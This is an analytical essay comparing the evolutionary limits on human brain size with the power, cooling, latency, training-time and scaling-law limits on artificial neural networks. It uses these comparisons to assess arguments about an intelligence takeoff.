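If benefits grow with the logarithm of brain size, better tissue adds the same 1,871 units to every brain, so a large brain's advantage over a small one stays the same. If better wiring caused hominin brains to grow, the benefit of each increase in size must have fallen more slowly than it does with a logarithm, at least over the sizes those brains passed through.

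That would be evidence for the takeoff argument. But food and help with children both probably became easier to get, and each change would have led to larger brains on either curve. The evidence also covers only brains up to the size of ours.

Yudkowsky also argues from the speed of evolution. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and if it does spread, it takes about

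2 × ln N / s generations

A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. One with a 0.3% advantage would take 8,750 generations and would be lost more than 99 times out of 100. If each improvement in intelligence had raised fitness much less than the one before, hominin evolution should have slowed drastically, and he sees no sign of such a slowdown in the fossils or tools.

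This is a good argument that intelligence kept increasing fitness for a long time, but much of the gain in intelligence may have had nothing to do with brain size. Yudkowsky himself thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) suggests the opposite. In mammals, the size of almost every part of the brain can be predicted from the size of the whole, so there is little sign of new specialised parts in humans. Abilities such as grammar may therefore have come from having more of the same circuits. If so, extra size was very valuable at least once. But circuits can be rewired without changing size, so volume measurements cannot settle the question.

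### Trade-offs within cognition

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011) that some limits lie in thinking itself. Too much of a useful ability can do harm. For example, stimulants tend to help people who have trouble concentrating but can make others perform worse, perhaps because someone who concentrates too hard misses what is happening around them. Improving one ability can also damage another. People who remember almost everything may struggle to put painful events out of mind or to see what separate events have in common.

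If trade-offs like these are general, the human brain would have had little room to improve even with more food and easier births, and a machine might face the same problem. For example, any system with limited time has to choose between searching for new options and using the best one it has found.

A partial reply is that a trade-off between two abilities at one brain size doesn't prevent a larger brain from doing better at both, just as a family with a bigger budget can spend more on both food and rent. People who score well on one mental test also tend to score well on others, which is the reverse of what strong trade-offs would produce. But differences in general health could hide a trade-off between abilities, as differences in food may have hidden one between organs in the Tibetan toads.

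Machines can also avoid some of these trade-offs by running several copies with different settings, such as one cautious and one adventurous. They would still need a way to decide which copy to believe. Hills and Hertwig give a good reason to doubt that any single ability can be increased without harm, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence as a whole can't increase much further.

### The environment as the bottleneck

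In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that what a mind can do depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and a child raised without human company doesn't grow up able to do what other people can. Most of our problem-solving ability is stored outside our heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. A cleverer brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon run out of things it could do better, and improving the surroundings takes a whole civilisation. He adds that science seems to progress at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

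On this view, a larger brain would have been of little use to a forager with nobody to learn from, and Muthukrishna's simulation produces the same result. The view would also help explain why extra brain tissue could have added little fitness at the end of the Ice Age.

Yudkowsky had already considered a related idea, that humans did so well because they crossed a one-time threshold when they began to pass on knowledge. He replies that communication isn't enough, because he thinks chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from one brain to another would still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He adds that people may be only just over the threshold, since machines could copy whole skills exactly. But he accepts that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

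He blames the steady pace of science on people and institutions, because new scientists duplicate one another's training and bureaucracies ignore good ideas. A single machine spread over more hardware might not have these problems. His explanation is plausible, but he offers it as a guess, and ideas may also get harder to find.

Chollet is right that intelligence needs something to work on. But his argument would be weaker against a machine that could run experiments and build equipment than against one that could only think. That machine could change its surroundings as people have, although it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

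### Elephants and whales

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, points out that elephants and whales have few of the limits on head size that humans have, yet their brains levelled off at roughly similar numbers of neurons. If more neurons were still very useful, these animals should have gone much further. (He also argues from the amount of data that a person has to learn from in a lifetime.)

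Neuron counts support his claim only roughly. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in ours. About 98% of them are in the cerebellum, leaving 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, compared with about 16 billion in humans. Another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its cortex. These cortical counts are similar only in that they are within a factor of ten of one another.

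Lack of food is a poor explanation for why elephants didn't evolve larger brains. By Kleiber's law, a 5,000 kg elephant uses about 42,000 kcal a day at rest. If its 5 kg brain used as much energy per gram as a human's, it would use about 1,300 kcal of that, or 3%. Doubling the brain's size would raise the elephant's resting energy needs by only 3%, compared with 22% for a human. Elephants could probably have fuelled a larger brain, but the benefits seem not to have justified even this small increase in energy use.

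Signal delay may also have made extra neurons less useful to elephants. According to Scientific American, signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's, and an elephant has to use part of its brain to plan each step because its reflexes are so slow.

Elephants and whales also have fewer uses for extra intelligence. A whale couldn't make a better tool even if it thought of one, and an elephant eats plants, so it doesn't need to outwit prey. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a roomy birth canal doesn't by itself lead to an enormous brain, but much weaker evidence about what more neurons would do for an animal with hands and language, or for a machine.

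### Descendants and discoveries

The fitness gained from a larger brain depends on two things:

fitness gained per cm³ = ability gained per cm³ × fitness gained per unit of ability

The point at which brains stopped growing is evidence only about how much a larger brain added to fitness, which depends on both how much ability it added and how much that ability helped people survive and reproduce. A hunter who already catches nearly every deer he hunts gains little food from being cleverer, even if another 100 cm³ of brain would have made him a much better mathematician. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person of his time, who had one child. If ability was still rising quickly with brain size when fitness levelled off, we would badly underestimate what intelligence can do for science by judging from the cap.

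Strong selection for larger brains could also lead us to overestimate how useful extra intelligence is. If people prefer clever partners, someone who is only slightly cleverer than the neighbours may have many more children, so selection could have been strong even if the extra ability was small. A scientific problem, by contrast, stays unsolved until someone is good enough to solve it, however they compare with other people.

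Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, separates the value of intelligence for survival from its value as a means to other ends. He doubts its survival value, because horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000. The comparison is unfair because it sets a whole group of species against a single young one. But the distinction is useful, because the takeoff argument depends only on the value of intelligence as a means to other ends, and Klotz accepts that intelligence gives people extraordinary power over their surroundings. A machine that made many discoveries would matter a great deal even if it left no descendants.

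### Measuring the two slopes

To measure how brain size affects fitness, researchers would need brain scans and complete family histories from people living without modern medicine or contraception. Suppose that each standard deviation of brain volume changes the number of surviving children by 1%, and that family size varies by about as much as its average. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the number of people needed is

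(2 / 0.01)² = 40,000

which is far more than the number of foragers anyone could scan. The result would also be the benefit minus the cost, and near the best size that should be close to zero whatever the shape of the benefit curve.

An experiment on animals would be more practical. Researchers could release guppies bred for different brain sizes into streams with predators and give some groups as much food as they could eat. Survival in the well-fed groups would come closer to measuring the benefit of a larger brain apart from the energy it needs. The experiment would need at least three brain sizes to show how the benefit changes with size, because a straight line and a logarithm can both fit any two points. The result might not hold for humans.

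Comparing people provides little evidence about whether greater intelligence would help science and technology. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than other people's, so brain size cannot explain most of the difference in what scientists achieve. Yudkowsky also notes that a 25% larger brain cannot automatically produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. Neither fact shows what ten times as many neurons would do.

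A direct test would be to build one design at several sizes, give every version the same unsolved research problems and count the solutions. Ordinary tests wouldn't be enough, because scores stop rising once a system answers everything correctly. Nobody can do this with human brains, but AI developers already build networks of the same design at different sizes.

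## Power, heat, signal delay and training time in artificial systems

Developers enlarge an artificial neural network by giving it more parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and running it on more computer chips. Companies can build more data centres to house the chips, so childbirth has no counterpart as a limit on the size of artificial systems, but energy, heat, signal delay and slow development do.

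### From 17 watts to 1,000 megawatts

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large data centers from permits, satellite images and the number of chips or cooling units. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle in the United States as the largest operating in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The second largest, Colossus 2, has about 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. At full capacity, New Carlisle would use as much power as 61 million human brains at 17 watts each.

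These figures are the most power the computing hardware can draw, which may be more than it draws on a given day. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A large site may also run thousands of unrelated jobs, so it isn't equivalent to one enormous brain.

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 40% of the roughly 136 gigawatts that 8 billion human brains use. Most of the data centres' work has nothing to do with AI.

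Unlike brains, computers use much less energy when they have nothing to do. An operator short of power can therefore pause some of the work, an option that a forager short of food doesn't have. The IEA reports that the load in an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. These swings cause problems for the electricity grid, and operators are installing batteries to smooth them.

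Brains also learn and work at the same time with the same tissue, whereas developers mostly train a network first, adjusting its parameters until it performs well, and then run the finished version for users. Training one network with all of New Carlisle's hardware at full power for three months would take about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). A brain that uses 17 watts takes about 3,000 kWh to reach the age of 20, so this training run would use as much energy as about 760,000 brains do in their first 20 years.

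Running the network for one user takes much less electricity than training it. A simple text query typically uses less electricity than a television does over the same time, and the IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with such a query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Making videos, reasoning at length or carrying out a task with many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. After training ends, the energy used to run the network continues to rise with the number of users and the difficulty of their requests.

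### Connections, memory and money

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of global demand. The harder problem is getting a gigawatt to one place soon. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can currently support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, which cites the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The IEA doesn't expect companies to build all of this capacity.

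Building a power station beside the data centre avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the station needs spare capacity because turbines require maintenance and demand fluctuates. The IEA estimates that a site relying on its own gas power needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the outlook, reports that companies have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but have only 5.6 GW under construction. It gives waiting times of five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers.

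Chips are also in short supply. High-end memory takes one to two years to obtain, and the IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips use to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories lack capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Even so, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for running AI was growing much faster than supply.

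Money also limits the size of artificial systems. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise by a further 75% in 2026. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Companies can no longer pay for all of this construction and computing from their own funds, so construction depends partly on whether lenders and investors expect data centres to earn enough.

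These shortages are more like a temporary constraint than a fixed limit. They determine how much capacity a company can get this year, and suppliers have a strong reason to relieve them.

### Getting heat out of a rack

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and a coolant has to carry it away, as blood does in a brain. If the heat doubles, the coolant flow must also double to keep the temperature the same.

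Most data centres cool their computers by blowing air through racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues surveyed more than 800 owners and operators for *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) and found that the most common rack still draws only 4 to 5 kilowatts. AI racks are approaching 100 kilowatts, according to the *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) from the property consultancy JLL.

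If the air may warm by 15 °C on its way through, a 5-kilowatt rack needs about 0.3 cubic metres of air a second. A 100-kilowatt rack needs 5.6, which would mean a wind of about 17 kilometres an hour through the whole front of the cabinet and much faster air in the narrow gaps between components. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 1.6 litres a second would do the same job. Operators of AI racks therefore pipe liquid to the chips. (A brain has liquid cooling as well, in the form of blood, and needs it less. It produces about 13 watts per litre of tissue, compared with nearly 80 per litre of a 100-kilowatt rack.)

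Heat is getting harder to remove because manufacturers keep packing chips closer together, partly to shorten the connections between them. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027.

Engineers measure the additional energy with power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power used by the whole site / power used by its computers

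According to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 means that each kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling, fans, pumps and wiring losses. The average PUE in the operators' survey fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.52 in 2026, and new sites often reach 1.3 or lower. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon. At that ratio, New Carlisle would need about 200 MW in addition to the 1,037 MW for computing.

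Cooling adds perhaps a fifth to the electricity bill of a good new data centre. Evaporating water can lower that figure, but this is less useful in a desert, where water is scarce. Cooling is expensive, but there is no sign in these figures that heat will stop data centres from growing, since adding a second rack with its own cooling pipes doesn't make the first one hotter.

### Chips that wait for one another

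Spreading chips across separate racks makes them easier to cool, but the racks must exchange data to train one network. Training is a long series of small corrections to the network's parameters. For each correction, the chips run a batch of text through the network, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the errors, and make the changes. The corrections have to happen in order because each builds on the one before.

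Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates two limits that follow from this. The first concerns efficiency. Most of the work consists of multiplying large square tables of numbers. For tables with d rows, a chip does about 2d³ operations and moves 3d² numbers in or out of memory, or

2d³ / 3d² = 2d / 3 operations for each number moved

Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 3,000 rows each takes 2,000 operations for every number moved to or from memory, while tables with 300 rows take only 200. A developer who spreads a training run over more chips must cut the tables into smaller pieces, and eventually the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run reaches this point at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers could go further, but each chip would do less and less of the work.

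The second limit, the "latency wall", is stricter, because more chips don't help at all. A message between two chips takes some minimum time however little it contains. Waiting for these messages alone takes

shortest training time = (20N / B) × 4L × τ

where N is the number of parameters, B the amount of text in a batch, L the number of layers in the network and τ the delay for each exchange. Text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Epoch AI assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The first bracket is therefore the number of corrections. The 4 is there because the chips exchange results twice per layer on the way forward through the network and twice on the way back.

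With 4 million tokens in a batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds (millionths of a second), each correction includes 4.3 milliseconds of waiting. The table applies this calculation to networks of different sizes.

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Shortest training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 day |
| 40 trillion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10 days |
| 400 trillion | 2 × 10³¹ | 100 days |
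| 4,000 trillion | 2 × 10³³ | 2.7 years |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Training runs could grow 40-fold before efficiency falls and 40,000-fold before they reach the latency wall. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the first increase would take a little over two years and the second between six and seven.

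Both limits depend on how developers train their networks. Larger batches mean fewer corrections, though beyond some size each batch teaches the network little more than a smaller one would. If batches can grow as fast as one recent estimate suggests, the efficiency limit would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Networks with fewer layers would also help, but researchers have published little on how this affects their ability. Faster connections are the obvious remedy, but signal delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of the hardware.

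Delay also complicates the popular claim that machines could think much faster than people. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. It calculates that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if one neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row. This is an estimate of what hardware might allow, not of what large networks do now. In Epoch AI's example, a single forward pass, which produces at most a few words, involves 2.2 milliseconds of waiting, about as long as the fastest signals take to cross the human cortex.

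The machine completes 240 exchanges in those 2.2 milliseconds, however, so each one is still hundreds of times faster than a signal crossing the cortex. Machines are faster, but a network spread over many chips loses much of the speed its transistors could offer.

### The longest sensible training run

A developer could avoid some of these problems by training for longer. If a run lasted ten years instead of three months, each correction could take 40 times as long. Nobody does this, because somebody else would start later with better chips and methods and finish first.

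Epoch AI's *The longest training run* turns this into a calculation. Suppose that a developer has a deadline and must decide when to start, and that the run keeps the hardware and methods it starts with. With T for the length of the run in years and g for the rate at which hardware and methods improve,

useful training by the deadline ∝ T × e^(−gT)

A longer run has more time but starts with worse technology. The best length is 1/g. In Epoch AI's updated figures, better methods make each unit of computing go 3 times as far every year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much of it. Then

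g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40

and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

| Length of run (months) | Useful training, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 8.6 | 100% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 18 | 70% |
| 24 | 46% |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the model gives only a weak reason to prefer a training run of 9 months to one of 12, but a good reason to avoid one of two years. The best length is also sensitive to how quickly methods improve. If their efficiency only doubled each year, the best length would be 12 months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

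The length of the longest training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and on that trend it would reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers would then need more chips to keep up the pace, which would make signal delay a problem sooner.

Developers may not think this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the model against actual runs and disputes it. In a reply, a defender of the model accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they can see during training against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but still expects about a year to be the practical maximum. That seems right as long as progress stays fast. If progress slowed, a long run would make more sense.

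A slow childhood puts people at a partly similar disadvantage, but children born a year later don't have brains three times as good.

### One childhood for many copies

A trained network is stored as a file, so its owner can copy it onto other chips, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Each human brain has to grow from a single cell and spend years learning to talk, however much the child's parents know.

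Copying spreads the energy used in training over all the copies. If a developer ran a million copies of the network in the New Carlisle example, the 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours would come to 2,300 each, less than a human brain uses by the age of 20. Copying also removes most of the disadvantage of a slow childhood, because the developer has to train the network only once. Young foragers could die before they had children, but artificial systems avoid most of the equivalent danger because a failed training run can restart from a saved version.

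The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a machine would never need to eat or sleep. That is true of a stored model, but a running copy needs chips and electricity, so the number of copies that can work at once still depends on grid connections and memory-chip factories. Copies working on separate problems avoid the latency wall because they don't have to wait for one another.

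### Would a superintelligence need more power than exists?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint that had not gone through peer review, argue that energy rules out a machine far more intelligent than people, at least with present kinds of chip. They propose what they call the Erasi equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

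power needed = E × f × G × s

E is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts. G is the number of people the machine has to match together, and they choose 8 million, as an estimate of how many are planning and coordinating for humanity at any time. The machine should surpass them by a factor s of 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The remaining term, f, is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same thinking. They set it at 2.7 × 10¹⁴, which gives

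12 × 2.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8,000,000 × 3 = 7.8 × 10²² watts

That is over 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On the optimistic assumptions that there is only one brain to surpass and the method is 1,000 times as efficient, the estimate is 10¹³ watts, still about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends heavily on f. Without it, the equation gives 288 MW, and New Carlisle already has more than three times that. Stiefel and Coggan take f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours for each second of brain activity. Scaled up to 100 billion neurons, this would be 2.7 GW, or 225 million times the power of a brain, but the preprint gives 900 million. Eight hours per second is about 29,000 times slower than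 real time, but the preprint uses 300,000. Multiplying the two corrected figures gives an f of about 6.5 × 10¹².

| | Preprint (watts) | Corrected (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million brains, detailed simulation | 8 × 10²² | 2 × 10²¹ |
| One brain, method 1,000 times as efficient | 1 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

The figure in the first row is still absurdly large. The second is now about 230 GW, a fifth of American generating capacity. The world's data centres have about 120 GW in total, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. So the optimistic case no longer supports the conclusion, even if one accepts the rest of the argument.

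A better reason to doubt it is that f measures the energy needed to simulate ion channels and membranes, not the energy needed to solve a problem. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator also uses far more energy than adding two numbers. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection and reply that a machine need not copy the brain's parts but must do as much computation, because each neuron is itself a complicated device and simplified ones "will certainly not suffice". That might be true of some human abilities, but they assume it without showing it. Language models made of very simple units already write, translate and program using a tiny fraction of the power that f would imply.

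The IEA finds that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Three years at that rate would cut energy use per task by a factor of at least 1,000. But the gains come from particular kinds of software and hardware, and they can't continue at that rate forever. They also apply only when the task stays the same, so switching from a simple question to a job that takes 1,000 times as much energy would offset three years of tenfold gains.

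The preprint is good evidence that simulating brains in molecular detail is a hopeless way to build a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much power a better method would need. Energy could easily limit how many copies of a superintelligence could run, or how fast they could run, without preventing the first one from being built.

### How fast the limits move

Hominin brains took more than three million years to triple in size. By Epoch AI's count, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*. Microsoft plans to have more than 2,200 MW of computing hardware at one site in Wisconsin in 2028, twice as much as New Carlisle has now.

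A company can buy turbines if power is short, or redesign the cooling if a rack overheats. It doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation, and it can change one part without altering the others, whereas a change to one gene can affect many parts of the body. Some of these fixes are slow by the industry's standards. A turbine ordered today may take five years to arrive, and new transmission lines can take longer. Engineers have struggled with the delay between chips for most of a decade.

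Other people bear some of the burden. The IEA expects emissions from the coal and gas that power data centres to rise by 70% by 2030. Residents near many sites oppose them because of higher electricity prices, though the agency hasn't yet found a clear link between data centres and those prices. If larger networks turned out to be only slightly more useful than smaller ones, investors could stop funding new sites well before developers reached any limit set by heat or signal delay.

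## What artificial networks gain from greater size

Developers can eventually overcome most limits on power and supply by spending more money, but they have little reason to unless larger networks can do more. To test whether they can, researchers train networks of one design at many sizes and fit formulas to the results. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict a network's error from its size, training data or training compute.

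### What one doubling was worth in 2022

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and L is the error, usually called the loss. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At L = 2, p is typically e^−2, or about 14%.

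E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little training.

The team tested its results by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. With the fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28), the formula gives

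L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

Doubling the parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, which reduces that term to 0.0660 and L to 1.919. The error falls by 0.9%, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 14.7%. Each further doubling removes 21% of what remains of the second term, so the next two lower L by 0.0138 and 0.0109, and all the doublings together could lower it by no more than 0.0835.

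Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters alone doubles the training compute. Doubling the tokens as well would lower the loss by another 0.029 but would raise the compute to four times the original amount.

In 2022, developers learned that they had been making their networks too large. The language model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as an earlier model, Gopher, but used about the same compute because it trained on more text than Gopher's 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on a broad exam-style test, compared with 60% for Gopher.

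### Corrections to the law

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The 2022 formula did not fit them well. The original team's software had stopped searching for the best values too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

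With the new values, doubling Chinchilla's parameters still reduces the error by 0.0175, but the estimated error from limited data falls by more than half, to 0.075. The old values implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla had. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* explains that one ratio can serve for networks of very different sizes because the exponents a and b are nearly equal.

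The best ratio depends on the text and the kind of network. For a model trained with as much compute as Gopher, the best size was 40 billion parameters with one collection of web text and 73 billion with another, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). The rule also minimises error only for a given training budget. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers now deliberately train them on far more text than the rule prescribes, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

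The formula is weakest for networks much larger than those in the experiments. Its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace part of the problem to adding the size and data terms separately, as if more parameters were equally useful with any amount of data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

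L = E + (A / N^a + B / D^b)^k

This cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% for three training runs well beyond the range of the fit, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's data. An error of 5% is more than five times the gain from doubling Chinchilla's parameters, so the 2022 formula is unreliable for predicting exactly how much a far larger network would gain.

### Why small gains can matter

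A 0.9% fall in error sounds negligible, but a small improvement at each step can make a long task much easier to finish. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the longest task it can complete with probability s has

H = ln s / ln p steps

| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed half the time |
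|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the mistakes and doubles the length of the task a network can complete. Halving the mistakes again would add only a quarter of a percentage point to accuracy but would roughly double the length again.

Real models violate both of the formula's assumptions, since they can correct mistakes and their accuracy changes as they go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then supplied the words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. Almost all the models got the first step right. The larger ones stayed accurate for longer, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and increasing their size did not prevent this.

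The experiment is good evidence that size can help even when a small model already knows how to do each step. It compared at most four sizes from any one family of models, which is too few to fit a law. It also doesn't show how to convert L into p. L averages over every token in ordinary text, including many that don't affect whether a task succeeds, so nobody can say how many more steps a model could complete if L fell by 0.0175.

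### Capability against training compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting the scores for guessing, they found that ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds. A model with an adjusted score of 50% would rise to 69%, and one with 90% to 95%.

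A constant gain for each tenfold increase produces a logarithmic curve, like the one in the second invented population. But among models from major developers, the gain was 1.10 in the half with less compute and only 0.47 in the half with more. This suggests that returns diminish faster than logarithmically at high compute, but each half contains only 61 models, and errors in the compute figures would also make the gain look smaller.

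Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. It rose about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Better methods shared across the industry improved performance only as much as 7.5 times more compute would have. These figures don't isolate the effect of size, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

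Developers of closed models, which people can use but not download, rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of. With that estimate, compute would explain more than the full 2.5-point rise in log-odds between GPT-4.5 and the model it was compared with. If the estimate is eight times too high and the gain per tenfold increase is still 0.79, compute would explain 2.2 points of the rise. The main result held when the team left out every model with an estimate from that website.

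The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and make up most of the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's table of recent models has a column for training compute but no figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders therefore can't confidently plot the strongest current models against compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They concluded that growth in this length is proportional to growth in compute. If compute grows only as fast as OpenAI projects, systems that complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. This forecast is fragile because compute, task length and much else in the industry all grew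 steadily from 2019 to 2025, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate. The researchers also assumed that AI systems can't keep speeding up their own improvement without more compute.

### Better results without a larger network

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and GPT-5 scores 150. Yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

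The explanation lies in how developers divide training between two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust it for particular tasks, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that, at that point, a model trained with the new post-training methods could match one with ten times as much pre-training. In its example, a developer who spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets a model as good as one that previously took $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies from test to test.

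Reinforcement learning also makes extra computation more valuable when a model is used. A model that has learned to check and revise its work can gain from writing thousands of tokens before it answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into a reasoning model, R1, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 133 to 140, about as much as the best non-reasoning models gained in a year. In the running-total experiment, V3 failed at four steps in a single turn, while R1 could do more than 100. However, a developer pays for training only once but pays for the extra computation with every request.

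Greater size still helped, but other improvements were cheaper. The blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how good GPT-4.5 should have been in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted.

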